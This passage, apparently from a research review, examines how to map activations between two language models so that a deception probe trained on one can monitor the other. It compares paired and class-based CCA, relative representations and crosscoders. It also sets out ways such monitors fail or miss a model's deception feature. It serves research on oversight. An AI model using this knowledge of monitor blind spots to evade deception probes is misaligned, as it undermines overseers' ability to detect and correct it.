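Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and SVCCA lost its upward trend too. The trend remained for mutual nearest neighbours, which finds the ten closest inputs to each input in each network and measures how many the two networks have in common. Two unrelated networks of any width would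 share about 1% of neighbours here. This score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, the paper builds a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each network, it joins all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. After the same correction, this measure also increased with model size, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

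This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems. When all distances differ, the shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. Some of the correlation between the two measures therefore follows from how they are defined.

You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. When a 10% difference in length removed about 60% of the credit, the nearest-neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score kept 35%. When a 1% difference removed about 60%, both scores kept less than 6%. A stricter test must lower the scores, as You and colleagues note, so it is more informative that the advantage of larger models also faded on both measures. The two studies therefore agree that distances converge much less than neighbours do.

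Neither study establishes whether a linear map exists. Stretching changes distances, so distances can differ between two models even if an invertible linear map relates their features exactly. Shared neighbours don't establish a linear map either, because gently bending a flat sheet of points keeps most neighbours together, but no linear map can flatten it again. The SVCCA result is more relevant because SVCCA ignores stretching within the directions it keeps. Its flat trend suggests that the features of larger vision and language models are no closer to being linear maps of each other than those of smaller ones.

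An overseer usually has an easier problem, because both language models can read the same text. The overseer can test directly whether their features match by fitting a map between them and searching for matching texts. This worked well for Kim and colleagues on the models that passed their screening. Such a result is more likely if capable models converge, but an overseer can run the test without assuming that they do.

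### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

The method of relative representations compares networks without fitting a map between them. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues published it in 2023, and Maiorca (2026) presents it in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*. The researcher chooses some inputs as anchors and runs them through both networks. For each network, the researcher then describes every other input by the cosine of the angle between its activation and each anchor's activation. With k anchors, each input becomes a list of k numbers, whatever the widths of the networks.

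In the example of the two people who saw two houses and two bottles, let house 1 and bottle 1 be the anchors. The first person's response to house 2 is (2, −1), and its cosines with the anchor responses (2, 1) and (−2, 1) are 0.6 and −1. The second person's response to house 2 is (1, 2), and its cosines with (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) are also 0.6 and −1. The cosines match even though the two people's responses differ by a quarter turn, and no one has to estimate that turn. A classifier trained on one network's cosines can therefore run on the other's, and Bakker and Louizos built their portable monitors on this idea.

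Rotating a network's activations or rescaling them all equally leaves the cosines unchanged, but stretching them along one axis changes the cosines. If we double the first person's voxel 1, the cosine between house 1 and house 2 rises from 0.6 to 0.88. Relative representations therefore depend on the networks having similar angles between inputs, and they can't correct differences such as stretching, which CCA ignores. Moving the origin also changes the angles, so a researcher may need to centre each network's activations first.

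The anchors have to be the same inputs in both networks, or at least inputs with the same meaning, so this is a form of paired alignment. An overseer could instead try class means as anchors, which would require only labels. But with two equally common classes and centred activations, the two means point in opposite directions, so the second cosine is always the negative of the first. Each input then gets only one useful number, which is the same limit of L − 1 directions as before.

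### Translating without matched inputs

If two networks arrange inputs in the same shape, a researcher may be able to match the shapes without knowing which inputs correspond. But the match can be wrong, as the example of the houses and bottles shows. Each person's four responses form a rectangle, and four rotations or reflections map the first person's rectangle onto the second's. All four fit the unlabelled responses perfectly, but only one is correct. The others swap the items within each class, swap the classes, or do both.

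Adding class labels rules out the two maps that swap houses with bottles, leaving the same two that fitted the class sums earlier. If we also know which responses house 1 produced in each person, only the correct map remains. More generally, Maiorca notes that correspondence between inputs breaks the symmetry between arbitrary coordinate systems.

Large sets of activations are unlikely to be as symmetrical as a rectangle, so their shapes alone could determine a single map between them. Marcos-Manchón et al. had fair success with this approach between brains, where a rotation fitted without paired data identified most images. But a rotation can match two shapes only if the distances between their points are similar, and Gröger et al. and You et al. found that vision and language models converge least in these distances. When the distances agree only roughly, a map that swaps two similar groups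 of inputs may fit almost as well as the correct one. An overseer could catch such a swap by running a few of the same texts through both models.

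## How would class-based alignment be run on two language models?

Nobody appears to have published a test of class-based CCA between two language models. In the closest study, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), every model still read the same inputs. The study compared 23 models from four families on 6,678 ready-made answers, about half of which were sycophantic, meaning that they conformed to what the user believed or preferred. For each model, Wang and colleagues used a classifier to select between 42 and 101 units that predicted sycophancy. They reduced the activations of these units to between 2 and 22 dimensions with PCA, then ran ordinary paired CCA on each pair of models. They used the labels only to select the units and to set the signs of the matched directions.

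The canonical correlations averaged 0.515, compared with 0.222 for units chosen at random. Some of this increase is automatic, because if a weighted sum of units in each model correlates with the label at 0.9, the two sums must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. In models with only two dimensions, one strong pair also raises the average considerably. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlations on the same answers they used to fit CCA, and they present the results as descriptive.

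In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared class means but didn't fit a map to them. They ran 200 short prompts in ten categories through five small models, averaged each model's activations within each category, and measured whether the models agreed on which categories were close together. The average rank correlation was 0.914, but code and non-English text inflated it because every model placed them far from everything else. Without those two categories it fell to 0.808, compared with 0.627 for shuffled labels (p ≈ 0.048). Individual prompts gave much clearer evidence of agreement. A prompt had the same nearest neighbour in two models 32% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance.

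### Prompts, labels and layers

Most parts of the brain procedure have an obvious counterpart.

| Brain study | Two language models |
|---|---|
| Person | Model |
| Picture or trial | Prompt, or a prompt with its answer |
| Brain region | Layer |
| Voxel | One number in the residual stream |
| Time point | Token position, but without a shared clock |
| Category of picture | Label, such as honest or deceptive |
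| Template | A shared space, or model A's own coordinates |

The researcher first collects labelled prompts for each model. The labels should not coincide with the topic, or the map may align topics instead. Gabriel and colleagues ran into this problem when a question's position in their shared space seemed to predict whether one model, Pythia, would answer it correctly. Pythia had answered none of 24 arithmetic questions correctly and 21 of 24 factual ones, so the position only indicated the type of question.

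A test of class labels must also use different prompts for the two models. If B's activations are a linear map of A's, the same map takes A's average over any group of prompts to B's average over that group. Even meaningless groups would then help to fit the map if both models read the same prompts. This may be why the shuffled labels still gave 0.627, though Gabriel and colleagues attribute that result to shallow properties that the models share, such as word length and rarity.

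The next step is to choose which layers to align. The simplest rule matches layers at the same relative depth, which would pair layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers with about layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) instead chose the layer with the highest average SVCCA correlation on a small sample. They matched layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, whereas relative depth would have given layer 12.

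A third option is to combine several layers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that takes A's activations at every layer and computes, for each input, how much each layer of A should contribute to each layer of B. Between models of similar size, the mapped activation was closest to B's activation for the same text 83% of the time, compared with 73% when layers were matched by relative depth. Using only the most heavily weighted layer gave substantially worse results.

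These last two methods need both models to read the same prompts. With only class labels, the researcher can't use canonical correlation to choose a layer, because CCA on single-vector class means normally gives perfect correlations at every layer. The researcher could instead choose the layer in each model where a linear classifier best predicts the label, but that already means training a probe on B.

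The final layers are the easiest to match but may not be the most useful. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett (2026) found that one model's activations could work with another's output step only in the last one or two layers. Gorbett interprets this as a sign of similar outputs rather than shared reasoning. If an overseer's deception probe uses a middle layer, a good match in the final layers doesn't show that the middle layer matches too.

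### One activation for each prompt

Tokenisers divide the same text differently, so the tenth token in A may not correspond to the tenth token in B. A common solution is to use the final token, as Sudakov and colleagues did, because only its activation can depend on the whole prompt. Another is to average the activations over all the tokens. Gabriel and colleagues compared five options and chose the average, although the final token separated the categories better in Mamba, their only non-transformer model.

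For a long answer, it may be better to average only over the relevant words. Wang and colleagues identified which characters in the text made up the words expressing the answer's position, then found the tokens that overlapped those characters in each model. This worked for every answer in all 23 models. For deception, the relevant words would be those that state the lie.

Paired alignment can use many positions in each text. Kim and colleagues matched prefixes, the parts of a text up to a given point, and compared the models' activations at the end of each prefix. When they added a new model, at least 99.83% of the existing prefixes ended on one of that model's token boundaries. A thousand passages with 100 prefixes each would give 100,000 paired rows, although neighbouring rows would be similar.

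The monitor should later use the same kind of activation that the map was fitted on. A map fitted on averages over whole answers may not work well on single tokens, just as maps fitted on the monkeys' time-averaged activity worked less well on the full time courses.

### Centring, reduction and fitting

Each model's activations need their own centre. Suppose a map sends B's activation y to μ_A + N(y − μ_B), where μ_A and μ_B are the two centres and N is a matrix. A probe with weights w and offset b on A then has weights Nᵀw on B, and its offset becomes

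b + w·μ_A − (Nᵀw)·μ_B

*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) makes the same correction when it transfers a classifier from one network to another. The earlier probe, with weights (1, −1), gave a deceptive answer at (3, 1) a score of +2 and an honest one at (1, 3) a score of −2. If B's first unit is always 5 higher, the uncorrected scores are +7 and +3, and the probe flags both answers as deceptive. The correction subtracts 5 from that unit, which restores the original scores.

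The centre also depends on the proportion of each class in the data. Suppose honest answers lie at −1 and deceptive ones at 1 in both models, but B's data contain nine honest answers for every deceptive one. B's mean is then −0.8, and subtracting it moves the honest answers to −0.2, close to a threshold at zero. A little variation among the honest answers would then produce many false alarms. Using the average of the two class means as the centre avoids this.

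The researcher may then reduce each model's activations with PCA. Procrustes requires the same number of dimensions in both models, but CCA doesn't. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) used 50 dimensions to compare vision and language models, while Wang and colleagues kept enough to explain 90% of the variance. PCA may discard the direction a probe uses, so the researcher can check that the probe still works after the reduction. Even among the units Wang and colleagues selected for sycophancy, the leading component was almost perpendicular to the classifier's direction, with an average cosine of 0.06.

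A limit set by the sample size can be mistaken for a property of the models. Gabriel and colleagues fitted each map on 128 prompts, which can supply at most 127 components after centring. When accuracy stopped improving at around 200 dimensions, they at first attributed this to the models.

For the fit itself, let mₖ and nₖ be the means of class k in A and B after centring on the average of the class means. C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices of the individual activations. Class-based CCA then takes four steps:

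1. Add up the products of matching class means: S = Σₖ mₖnₖᵀ.
2. Whiten with ridge regularisation: T = (C_A + λI)^(−1/2) S (C_B + λI)^(−1/2).
3. Take the SVD T = UΣVᵀ and keep only the L − 1 directions that L classes can determine. The projections are P_A = (C_A + λI)^(−1/2)U and P_B = (C_B + λI)^(−1/2)V.
4. Train the deception probe on A's projected activations and apply it to B's.

The final step of Supervised Hyperalignment would need a small change, because Yousefnezhad and colleagues assume that everyone sees the same stimulus at each time point. Each language model would instead need its own list of template rows, built from the labels of its own prompts.

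The best amount of regularisation depends on the layer. In the final layer, Gabriel and colleagues used rotations into a shared space to identify 91% of held-out prompts, compared with 82% using unregularised linear regression. In the middle layers, regression did better, identifying 56–67% compared with 26–40% for rotations. A rotation has fewer parameters to estimate, but it can't stretch one model's features to fit the other's.

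The alignment needs three separate sets of prompts: the first to fit the map; the second to choose the layer, the number of dimensions and λ; and the third for the final test. The centres and the PCA must be computed from the first set only. When Gabriel and colleagues fitted PCA on all their prompts, the test accuracy was 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points too high. Different wordings of the same question should also stay in the same set.

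With more than two models, the researcher can map all of them into one space instead of fitting a map for every pair. *MOSAIC* (2026) compares two ways of doing this for pathology image models, multi-set CCA and Procrustes rotations, and adds an overall scaling factor to each model's rotation. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) starts with rotations and then corrects the directions that still don't match.

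### How the data differ from brain recordings

Brain researchers use class labels largely because shared recordings are scarce. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues had only a few hundred paired images for each map, and averaged responses to repeated viewings because a person's response to the same picture varies. Spalding and colleagues pooled data across patients because collecting enough speech data from one patient takes a long time.

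An overseer with access to both models can run the same text through them as often as necessary. Running the same text through a model twice produces the same activations apart from small rounding differences, so there is little or no measurement noise to average away. Each run takes compute, but the supply of text is practically unlimited. For most pairs of models, there is therefore no shortage of data like the one that justifies class labels in brain research.

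Class-based alignment would also add noise that paired alignment avoids. If the two models read different deceptive answers, their class means differ partly because the answers differ. With 100 answers per class, the error in each model's mean is about a tenth of the standard deviation within the class. In paired alignment, both models read the same answers, so the differences between answers can help fit the map instead of adding noise.

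The other difference is that texts with the same label have no shared time course. Class averaging of brain recordings, as in ieeg-pipelines' *CCA_align_by_class*, relies on a shared time course to get many rows from each class. The twelfth token of one deceptive answer has no particular relation to the twelfth token of another, so averaging at each position would mostly capture how activations change with position in any text.

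Suppose an overseer has 20 classes and two models whose activations have 4,000 dimensions each:

- After centring, the 20 class means determine at most 19 directions, or about 0.5% of the 4,000. The other 3,981 remain unmatched.
- A general linear map has 4,000 × 4,000 = 16 million entries. Each of the 19 directions supplies 4,000 equations, or 76,000 in total.
- A rotation has only about 8 million free parameters, but fixing 19 directions still leaves more than 7.9 million of them undetermined.
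- If each class had a time course with 50 truly independent points, there would be 1,000 rows and up to 999 directions.
- With paired prompts, 4,001 prompts could determine all 4,000 directions, if the activations varied in every direction and an exact linear map existed.

Real models would need many more than 4,001 prompts because no linear map between them is exact and activations vary very little along some directions. But collecting more prompts is easy, whereas matching 4,000 directions by label would take 4,001 classes.

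The unmatched directions contain information that the models share. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well models agree on which sentences are similar. The score was 0.48 across all sentences and between 0.44 and 0.52 among sentences with related meanings, tasks, discourse or entities, but only 0.33 among sentences with related syntax. Models therefore agree on many distinctions within a class, and averaging over the class removes those distinctions.

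### Where labels could still help

Class labels are most useful when the two models can't be run on the same prompts. *Cluster Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2014) handles this case by linking two datasets through classes instead of individual pairs. For example, two companies might each hold labelled conversations they can't share. But they could fit a paired map on public text and keep the private conversations for training and testing the probe.

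The case for class-based alignment is stronger when the relevant state arises only as a model writes its own answer. A map fitted to paired activations from shared text might then miss the direction that matters, but labelled examples of each model's own lies would contain it.

Labels could also connect models that handle different languages or types of input, such as text and sound. Translations and captions often provide pairs, so labels would help mainly where pairs are missing. Even there, labels are not the only option, since Hoshen and Wolf's *Unsupervised Correlation Analysis* describes a way to link two datasets without pairs or labels.

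Averaging over many deceptive answers mostly cancels irrelevant differences in topic, length and wording. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same idea to translations, averaging the features that a concept's description activates in English with those it activates in French or Chinese. An overseer could use class averages to choose a set of relevant directions, then match those directions with paired prompts, much as Wang and colleagues did. This would keep more of the differences between individual lies than matching class means would.

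### A fair experiment

A suitable first test would use Gemma 2 9B as model A and Llama-3.1-8B as model B, with ten topics and an honest and a deceptive class for each. Each model would process 1,000 texts per class, or 20,000 in all. That total is well above the models' combined width of 7,680, below which paired CCA automatically produces perfect correlations. The 20 classes can supply up to 19 directions, but if deception shifts the activations in the same way for every topic, they supply only ten, nine for topic and one for deception.

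| Method | Texts for fitting | Labels from B | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-based CCA | Different for A and B | Yes | The method under test |
| Random labels | Different for A and B | Shuffled | Shows what the procedure produces without real labels |
| No map | Different for A and B | No | Shows the effect of PCA, centring and scaling alone |
| Paired Procrustes | Same for both | No | Allows only rotation and reflection |
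| Paired ridge regression | Same for both | No | Allows a general linear map |
| Paired CCA | Same for both | No | Shows what matching by text adds to CCA |
| Probe trained on B | B's only | Yes | Uses the same labels without a map |

The researcher needs to shuffle the random labels separately for A and B. For the comparison without a map, the researcher can run PCA on each model and match the components by rank, as Marcos-Manchón and colleagues did between brains. Paired CCA should be a serious competitor, not just a similarity score, because *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) already uses CCA projections to transform one model's representations. The probe trained on B should use exactly the same labelled activations from B as class-based CCA does.

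All the maps would then face the four tests of an alignment:

1. To test class separation, apply A's deception probe to B's mapped activations on new texts and measure the AUC. Two topics should play no part in fitting the map or the probe. The probe trained on B takes the same test.
2. For individual matching, search for each text among 400 others with the same label, where chance is about 0.25%. The search should run in both directions, because the scores can differ a lot. With layers matched by relative depth, Sudakov and colleagues found the right text 73% of the time when they searched from the mapped activation and 92% when they searched from B's own. For class-based CCA, the search should use only the directions that the labels determine, because arbitrary values in the others could hide a real match.
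3. To test a new concept, transfer a probe for harmful requests. Neither the labels nor the ten topics should involve harmful requests.
4. For intervention, map A's steering direction for deception to B and add it while B answers. B's own steering direction provides an upper comparison and random directions of the same length provide a lower one.

The experiment should also include a version in which each model writes its own honest and deceptive answers. The paired methods would still fit their maps on ordinary shared text, but the tests would use B's own answers. Class-based CCA has its best chance of beating the paired methods in this version.

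Repeating the experiment with 2, 20 and 200 classes, and with 100 to 20,000 texts, would show what limits each method. If the analysis above is right, paired maps should keep improving as texts are added. Class-based CCA should level off once its class means are accurate, and improve again only with more classes.

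## Which differences between networks break the mapping?

A class-based map can fit its prompts perfectly and still match a feature in one model to an unrelated feature in the other. Five differences between the networks or their prompts can cause this or a similar failure. Paired alignment can have the same problems, but it leaves evidence of most of them for an overseer who knows where to look.

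### Shared and private factors

For a single input, write the activations of models A and B as

x = A₀z + A₁u + ε_A

y = B₀z + B₁v + ε_B

The list z holds the factors both models represent, u holds those private to A, and v holds those private to B. Each column of a matrix is the direction in which one factor moves the activation, and the ε terms are noise. *Bayesian group latent factor analysis with structured sparsity* (2014) gives nearly the same equations and traces them to Browne's inter-battery factor analysis of 1979.

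Suppose the factors are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. If both models receive the same inputs, the cross-covariance of x and y is A₀B₀ᵀ. The private factors don't contribute to it, so with enough data, paired CCA matches only the factors the models share.

With class means, by contrast, a private factor enters the map whenever its average differs between the classes. This is because the mean of x over class k is A₀z̄ₖ + A₁ūₖ, where bars denote averages over that class. If model A's deceptive answers happened to be long and model B's formal, class-based alignment could match length in A to formality in B.

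### A nuisance variable that goes with the label

Let honesty be +1 for honest answers and −1 for deceptive ones, and let topic be +1 for medicine and −1 for finance. In the fitting prompts the two correlate at 0.8, so they have the same value in 90% of cases. Model A has one unit for honesty and one for topic. Model B has only a topic unit.

The class means are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8) in A, and 0.8 and −0.8 in B. Class-based CCA matches them with a correlation of 1. After whitening, A's weights are (1, 0), which is pure honesty, but they can only match topic in B, so a probe that is always right on A detects topic on B.

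| Answer | Topic | Share of fitting prompts | Share of balanced prompts | Reading from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Medicine | 45% | 25% | Honest (right) |
| Honest | Finance | 5% | 25% | Deceptive (wrong) |
| Deceptive | Medicine | 5% | 25% | Honest (wrong) |
| Deceptive | Finance | 45% | 25% | Deceptive (right) |

The reading is 90% accurate on the fitting prompts but 50% accurate once topic is independent of honesty. Holding out a random part of the fitting prompts wouldn't reveal this drop, because accuracy there would also be 90%, so the overseer needs prompts balanced on topic.

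Paired alignment gives a warning in this case. Honesty equals 0.8 times topic plus 0.6 times a remainder that is uncorrelated with topic, so in the model's terms, topic is a shared factor and the remainder is private to A. Paired CCA matches A's topic unit to B's and gives A's honesty unit no weight. A regression from B to A predicts honesty as 0.8 times topic, which leaves 36% of the variance in honesty unexplained. If the overseer refits the regression on balanced prompts, the unexplained share rises to 100%. But an overseer who applied A's probe to the regression's output without checking the unexplained variance would get the same 90% and 50% as before.

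The problem remains even when B represents honesty, if it represents honesty less clearly than topic. Suppose B also has an honesty unit, with added noise of variance 1. That unit alone would classify answers with 84% accuracy whatever the topic. Class-based CCA gives the topic unit 2.2 times as much weight as the honesty unit, because that works well on the fitting prompts, where accuracy rises to 91%. On balanced prompts, accuracy falls to 56%.

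### A feature that only one model has

Even without a nuisance variable, class-based alignment can't show that B lacks a feature. If nothing in B relates to honesty, its two class means still differ slightly by chance, and CCA matches them perfectly to A's.

With paired prompts, the overseer can look for a broken mapping in the residual, the part of A's activation that the map fails to predict from B's. The overseer should measure the residual along the probe's direction, because a map can explain nearly all of A's variance without capturing honesty at all. This means testing how well B's activations predict the probe's score on new prompts, which should again be balanced on likely nuisance variables.

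Within-class retrieval is a poor test for this failure because a map may match nearly every text to itself by subject and wording, even if B has no feature for honesty.

### A class that the models divide differently

The label "deceptive" may cover several kinds of answer. Suppose half of the deceptive answers are outright lies and the rest are half-truths, and consider one direction in each model.

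| Answer | Position in A | Position in B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Half-truth | 2 | 0 |
| Outright lie | 2 | 4 |

The class means are 0 and 2 in both models, so the map leaves every value unchanged and seems perfect. A threshold of 1 catches every deceptive answer in A. In B it catches the lies but misses all the half-truths, and no other threshold would separate the half-truths from the honest answers.

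Paired alignment reveals this if the prompts include both kinds of deception. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, a regression from B to A predicts every lie exactly but predicts 0.67 for every half-truth, when the true value is 2. An overseer who has labelled the subtypes can therefore find the problem by comparing the residuals of the two subtypes.

Without such labels, within-class retrieval is the better diagnostic. If a paired map finds the right text among some deceptive answers but not others, it probably crosses a boundary that lies in different places in the two models. The test is less informative for a class-based map, which will usually do badly at retrieval anyway because the labels fix few directions.

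### A feature in a form that a linear map can't read

B might represent honesty only through a combination of units. Suppose its first unit is +1 for formal answers and −1 for informal ones, and its second unit equals the first when the answer is honest and its negative when the answer is deceptive. Honest answers then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and deceptive ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two units is +1 for every honest answer and −1 for every deceptive one. But if formal and informal answers are equally common in each class, both class means are (0, 0), so class-based alignment has no difference between the classes to match.

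A paired linear map leaves all the variance in honesty unexplained here, just as it would if B had no such feature. To tell these cases apart, the overseer can train a small nonlinear classifier on B's activations. If it succeeds where a linear one fails, B has the information but doesn't encode it linearly. B might also split the feature across two layers. The unexplained variance should then shrink when the map takes both layers as input, as in the method of Sudakov and colleagues.

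*Variational Inference for Deep Probabilistic Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Karami and Schuurmans, 2020) describes a nonlinear version of the shared-and-private model, which keeps a linear layer of shared and private factors but generates each dataset from it with a deep network. However, any flexible map may compute the feature itself. A large enough network could compute from B's record of the words whether a statement is false, even if B never does.

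### Weak directions that whitening amplifies

The noise that whitening amplifies can be larger than a real difference between the classes. Suppose two models have 4,000 directions each and that, after whitening, honest and deceptive answers lie 2 standard deviations apart along one of them. With 100 texts per class, the estimated difference between the class means has a random error of about 0.14 in each direction. Over 4,000 directions, these errors form a vector of length 8.9, more than four times the real difference. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then about 0.22. With 10,000 texts per class, it would be about 0.91.

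None of this is visible in the fitting data, where the class means still correlate perfectly. Paired CCA also overfits weak directions, but its correlations then drop on new prompts. For either method, the overseer can compare residuals between fitting prompts and new prompts, and check whether the result holds with a larger ridge penalty.

Leaving the scales alone isn't safe either. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on four small language models whose typical activation sizes differed by up to three orders of magnitude. A combined score from all four models determines which features are active for each token. Without normalisation, Gemma contributed 93% of that score. With normalisation, each model contributed about a quarter. Reconstruction quality barely changed, rising from 91.9% to 93.0% of what separate autoencoders achieved, so that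 measure would not have revealed the imbalance.

### Removing a known nuisance variable

Partial CCA removes the influence of a nuisance variable before matching the datasets. If C is a matrix that records the variable for every row, the researcher replaces X with

X − C(CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX

This subtracts whatever a linear regression on C can predict. The researcher does the same to the other dataset, then runs ordinary CCA on the residuals.

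In the example where B represents only topic, this step removes all of B's activations, so the overseer can correctly conclude that B has no honesty direction to match. In the example where B also has a noisy honesty unit, all the weight goes to that unit, which is 84% accurate on any mix of topics.

In *EEG-based Decoding of Selective Visual Attention in Superimposed Videos*, Yao, De Swaef and colleagues (2024) showed 19 people two overlaid videos, each with one moving person, and asked them to follow one. They identified the attended video by correlating brain activity with the movement in each. Eye movements could have produced the same result, since the eyes follow movement and also disturb the electrical recording. To rule this out, the researchers used partial CCA, which regressed eye movements out of both the recordings and the video features. Average accuracy fell only from 62.7%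 to 61.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

The method removes only the linear effects of properties the researcher has measured. Yao and colleagues note that some nonlinear function of gaze position could still have helped their decoder, so they repeated the analysis with electrodes at the back of the head, far from the eyes, and found accuracy similar to that with all the electrodes. An overseer can label prompts by topic and length, but may not think of every property that distinguishes honest prompts from deceptive ones.

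Partial CCA also becomes weaker as the nuisance variable becomes more correlated with the label. With a correlation of 0.8, regressing out topic leaves 36% of the variance in honesty. At 0.95 it leaves about 10%, and if every deceptive answer is about finance it leaves nothing. In that case no analysis can separate the two variables, and the overseer has to collect different prompts.

*Canonical Representational Mapping for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) presents a related method that maximises the correlation between datasets while controlling for shared noise or irrelevant task conditions. One application maps a language model's activations to electrical recordings from inside the brains of people listening to a story. The method controls for the similarity between neighbouring moments in the story, which could otherwise make almost any two recordings of it correlate. The other applications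 separate context from episode in fMRI data and find patterns shared by two brain regions in rodents. The method seems well suited to comparing two networks, but the researcher still has to specify which variation is irrelevant.

### Estimating what is shared

Bayesian CCA estimates the shared and private factors instead of requiring a list of nuisance variables. *Bayesian Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Klami, Virtanen and Kaski, 2013) treats the two datasets as one, with a single set of factors. Each factor has one block of weights for A and another for B, and the fit favours solutions in which whole blocks are zero. A factor with a zero block for B is private to A, and a factor with two nonzero blocks is shared.

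*Brain-to-brain hyperclassification reveals action-specific motor mapping of observed actions in humans* (Smirnov, Lachat and colleagues, 2017) mapped brain activity between people doing different things. Two "actors" performed four hand actions in a scanner, such as gripping a ball or pointing, and 15 "observers" later watched videos of the actions in the same order. The researchers fitted Bayesian CCA to each actor-observer pair without using the action labels. They trained a classifier on the actor's brain activity and tested it on the observer's, mapped into the actor's coordinates, from a run left out of the fit. Accuracy was barely above the 25% chance level without the map, and 44% or 47% with it, depending on the set of brain regions.

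The actors could see their own hands, so the map might have matched one person's view of a hand to another's. Accuracy was 50% in early visual areas and 32% in premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. Smirnov and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an actor whose eyes were closed, and accuracy was still 42% to 43%. They also ran a permutation test in which they shuffled the observer's data in time before the fit.

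In the example with honesty and topic, Bayesian CCA on paired prompts should identify topic as the shared factor and assign 36% of the variance in A's honesty unit to a private factor. The other 64% is shared only because of how someone chose the prompts, which the method can't detect. The method also requires paired data, because private factors can look shared in class means.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder extends the idea to thousands of features. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models, and Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. An encoder reads both models' activations for the same text and computes a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Each model then has its own direction for every feature, and the crosscoder reconstructs the two activations as

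x ≈ Σⱼ fⱼaⱼ + c_A and y ≈ Σⱼ fⱼbⱼ + c_B

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the directions for feature j, and c_A and c_B are constant offsets. The feature strengths correspond to the factors in the shared-and-private model. Unlike the factors in CCA, the features can outnumber the dimensions of the activations, because only a few are active at once.

Researchers usually judge whether a feature is shared by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

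R = ‖aⱼ‖ / (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, a value near 1 a feature specific to A, and a value near 0 a feature specific to B.

### How crosscoders create false differences

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with Google's chat-trained version and found that many such features are not specific to one model. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty proportional to fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖), which creates false differences in two ways.

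One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature of strength 1 should contribute 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's. If the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.2 times the length of each model's direction, the best lengths are 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature then appears to be absent from the base model, although it is only weak there.

The other is decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents a shared concept with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together, instead of with one shared feature. The penalty is the same either way, so it does not favor the shared feature.

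To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and calculated the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, then divided it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Calculating the ratio separately for the reconstructed activations and the reconstruction errors shows which artefact is responsible. If the feature appears in the base model's errors, the penalty has shrunk it away, and if it appears in the reconstruction, other features already represent it.

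The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of inputs. This removes the pressure to shrink directions, and a concept split into two features now takes up two of that fixed number instead of one. Most chat-only features passed the test under this rule. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

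The surviving features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues used the lengths of the features' directions to rank 3,176 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder by how chat-specific they seemed. They added the top half to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, this closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, compared with 6% for the bottom half. One of the chat-only features responds when a user states something false, and several others relate to refusals.

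However, over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it captured. So if an overseer finds no deception feature specific to a new model, the model may still have one.

Another safeguard is to count how many specific features a crosscoder finds when no real difference exists. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, trains a second "null" crosscoder for this purpose. It accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null. For two networks, a suitable null would be a crosscoder between model A and a rotated copy of itself, where any specific feature would be a false positive because the two differ only by the rotation.

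### What is specific to one model?

A crosscoder can also miss real differences, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both models and a specific feature helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving some features for each model, so that a feature reserved for A can't help to reconstruct B. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder but usually also produced more false alarms. They consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking a spurious one.

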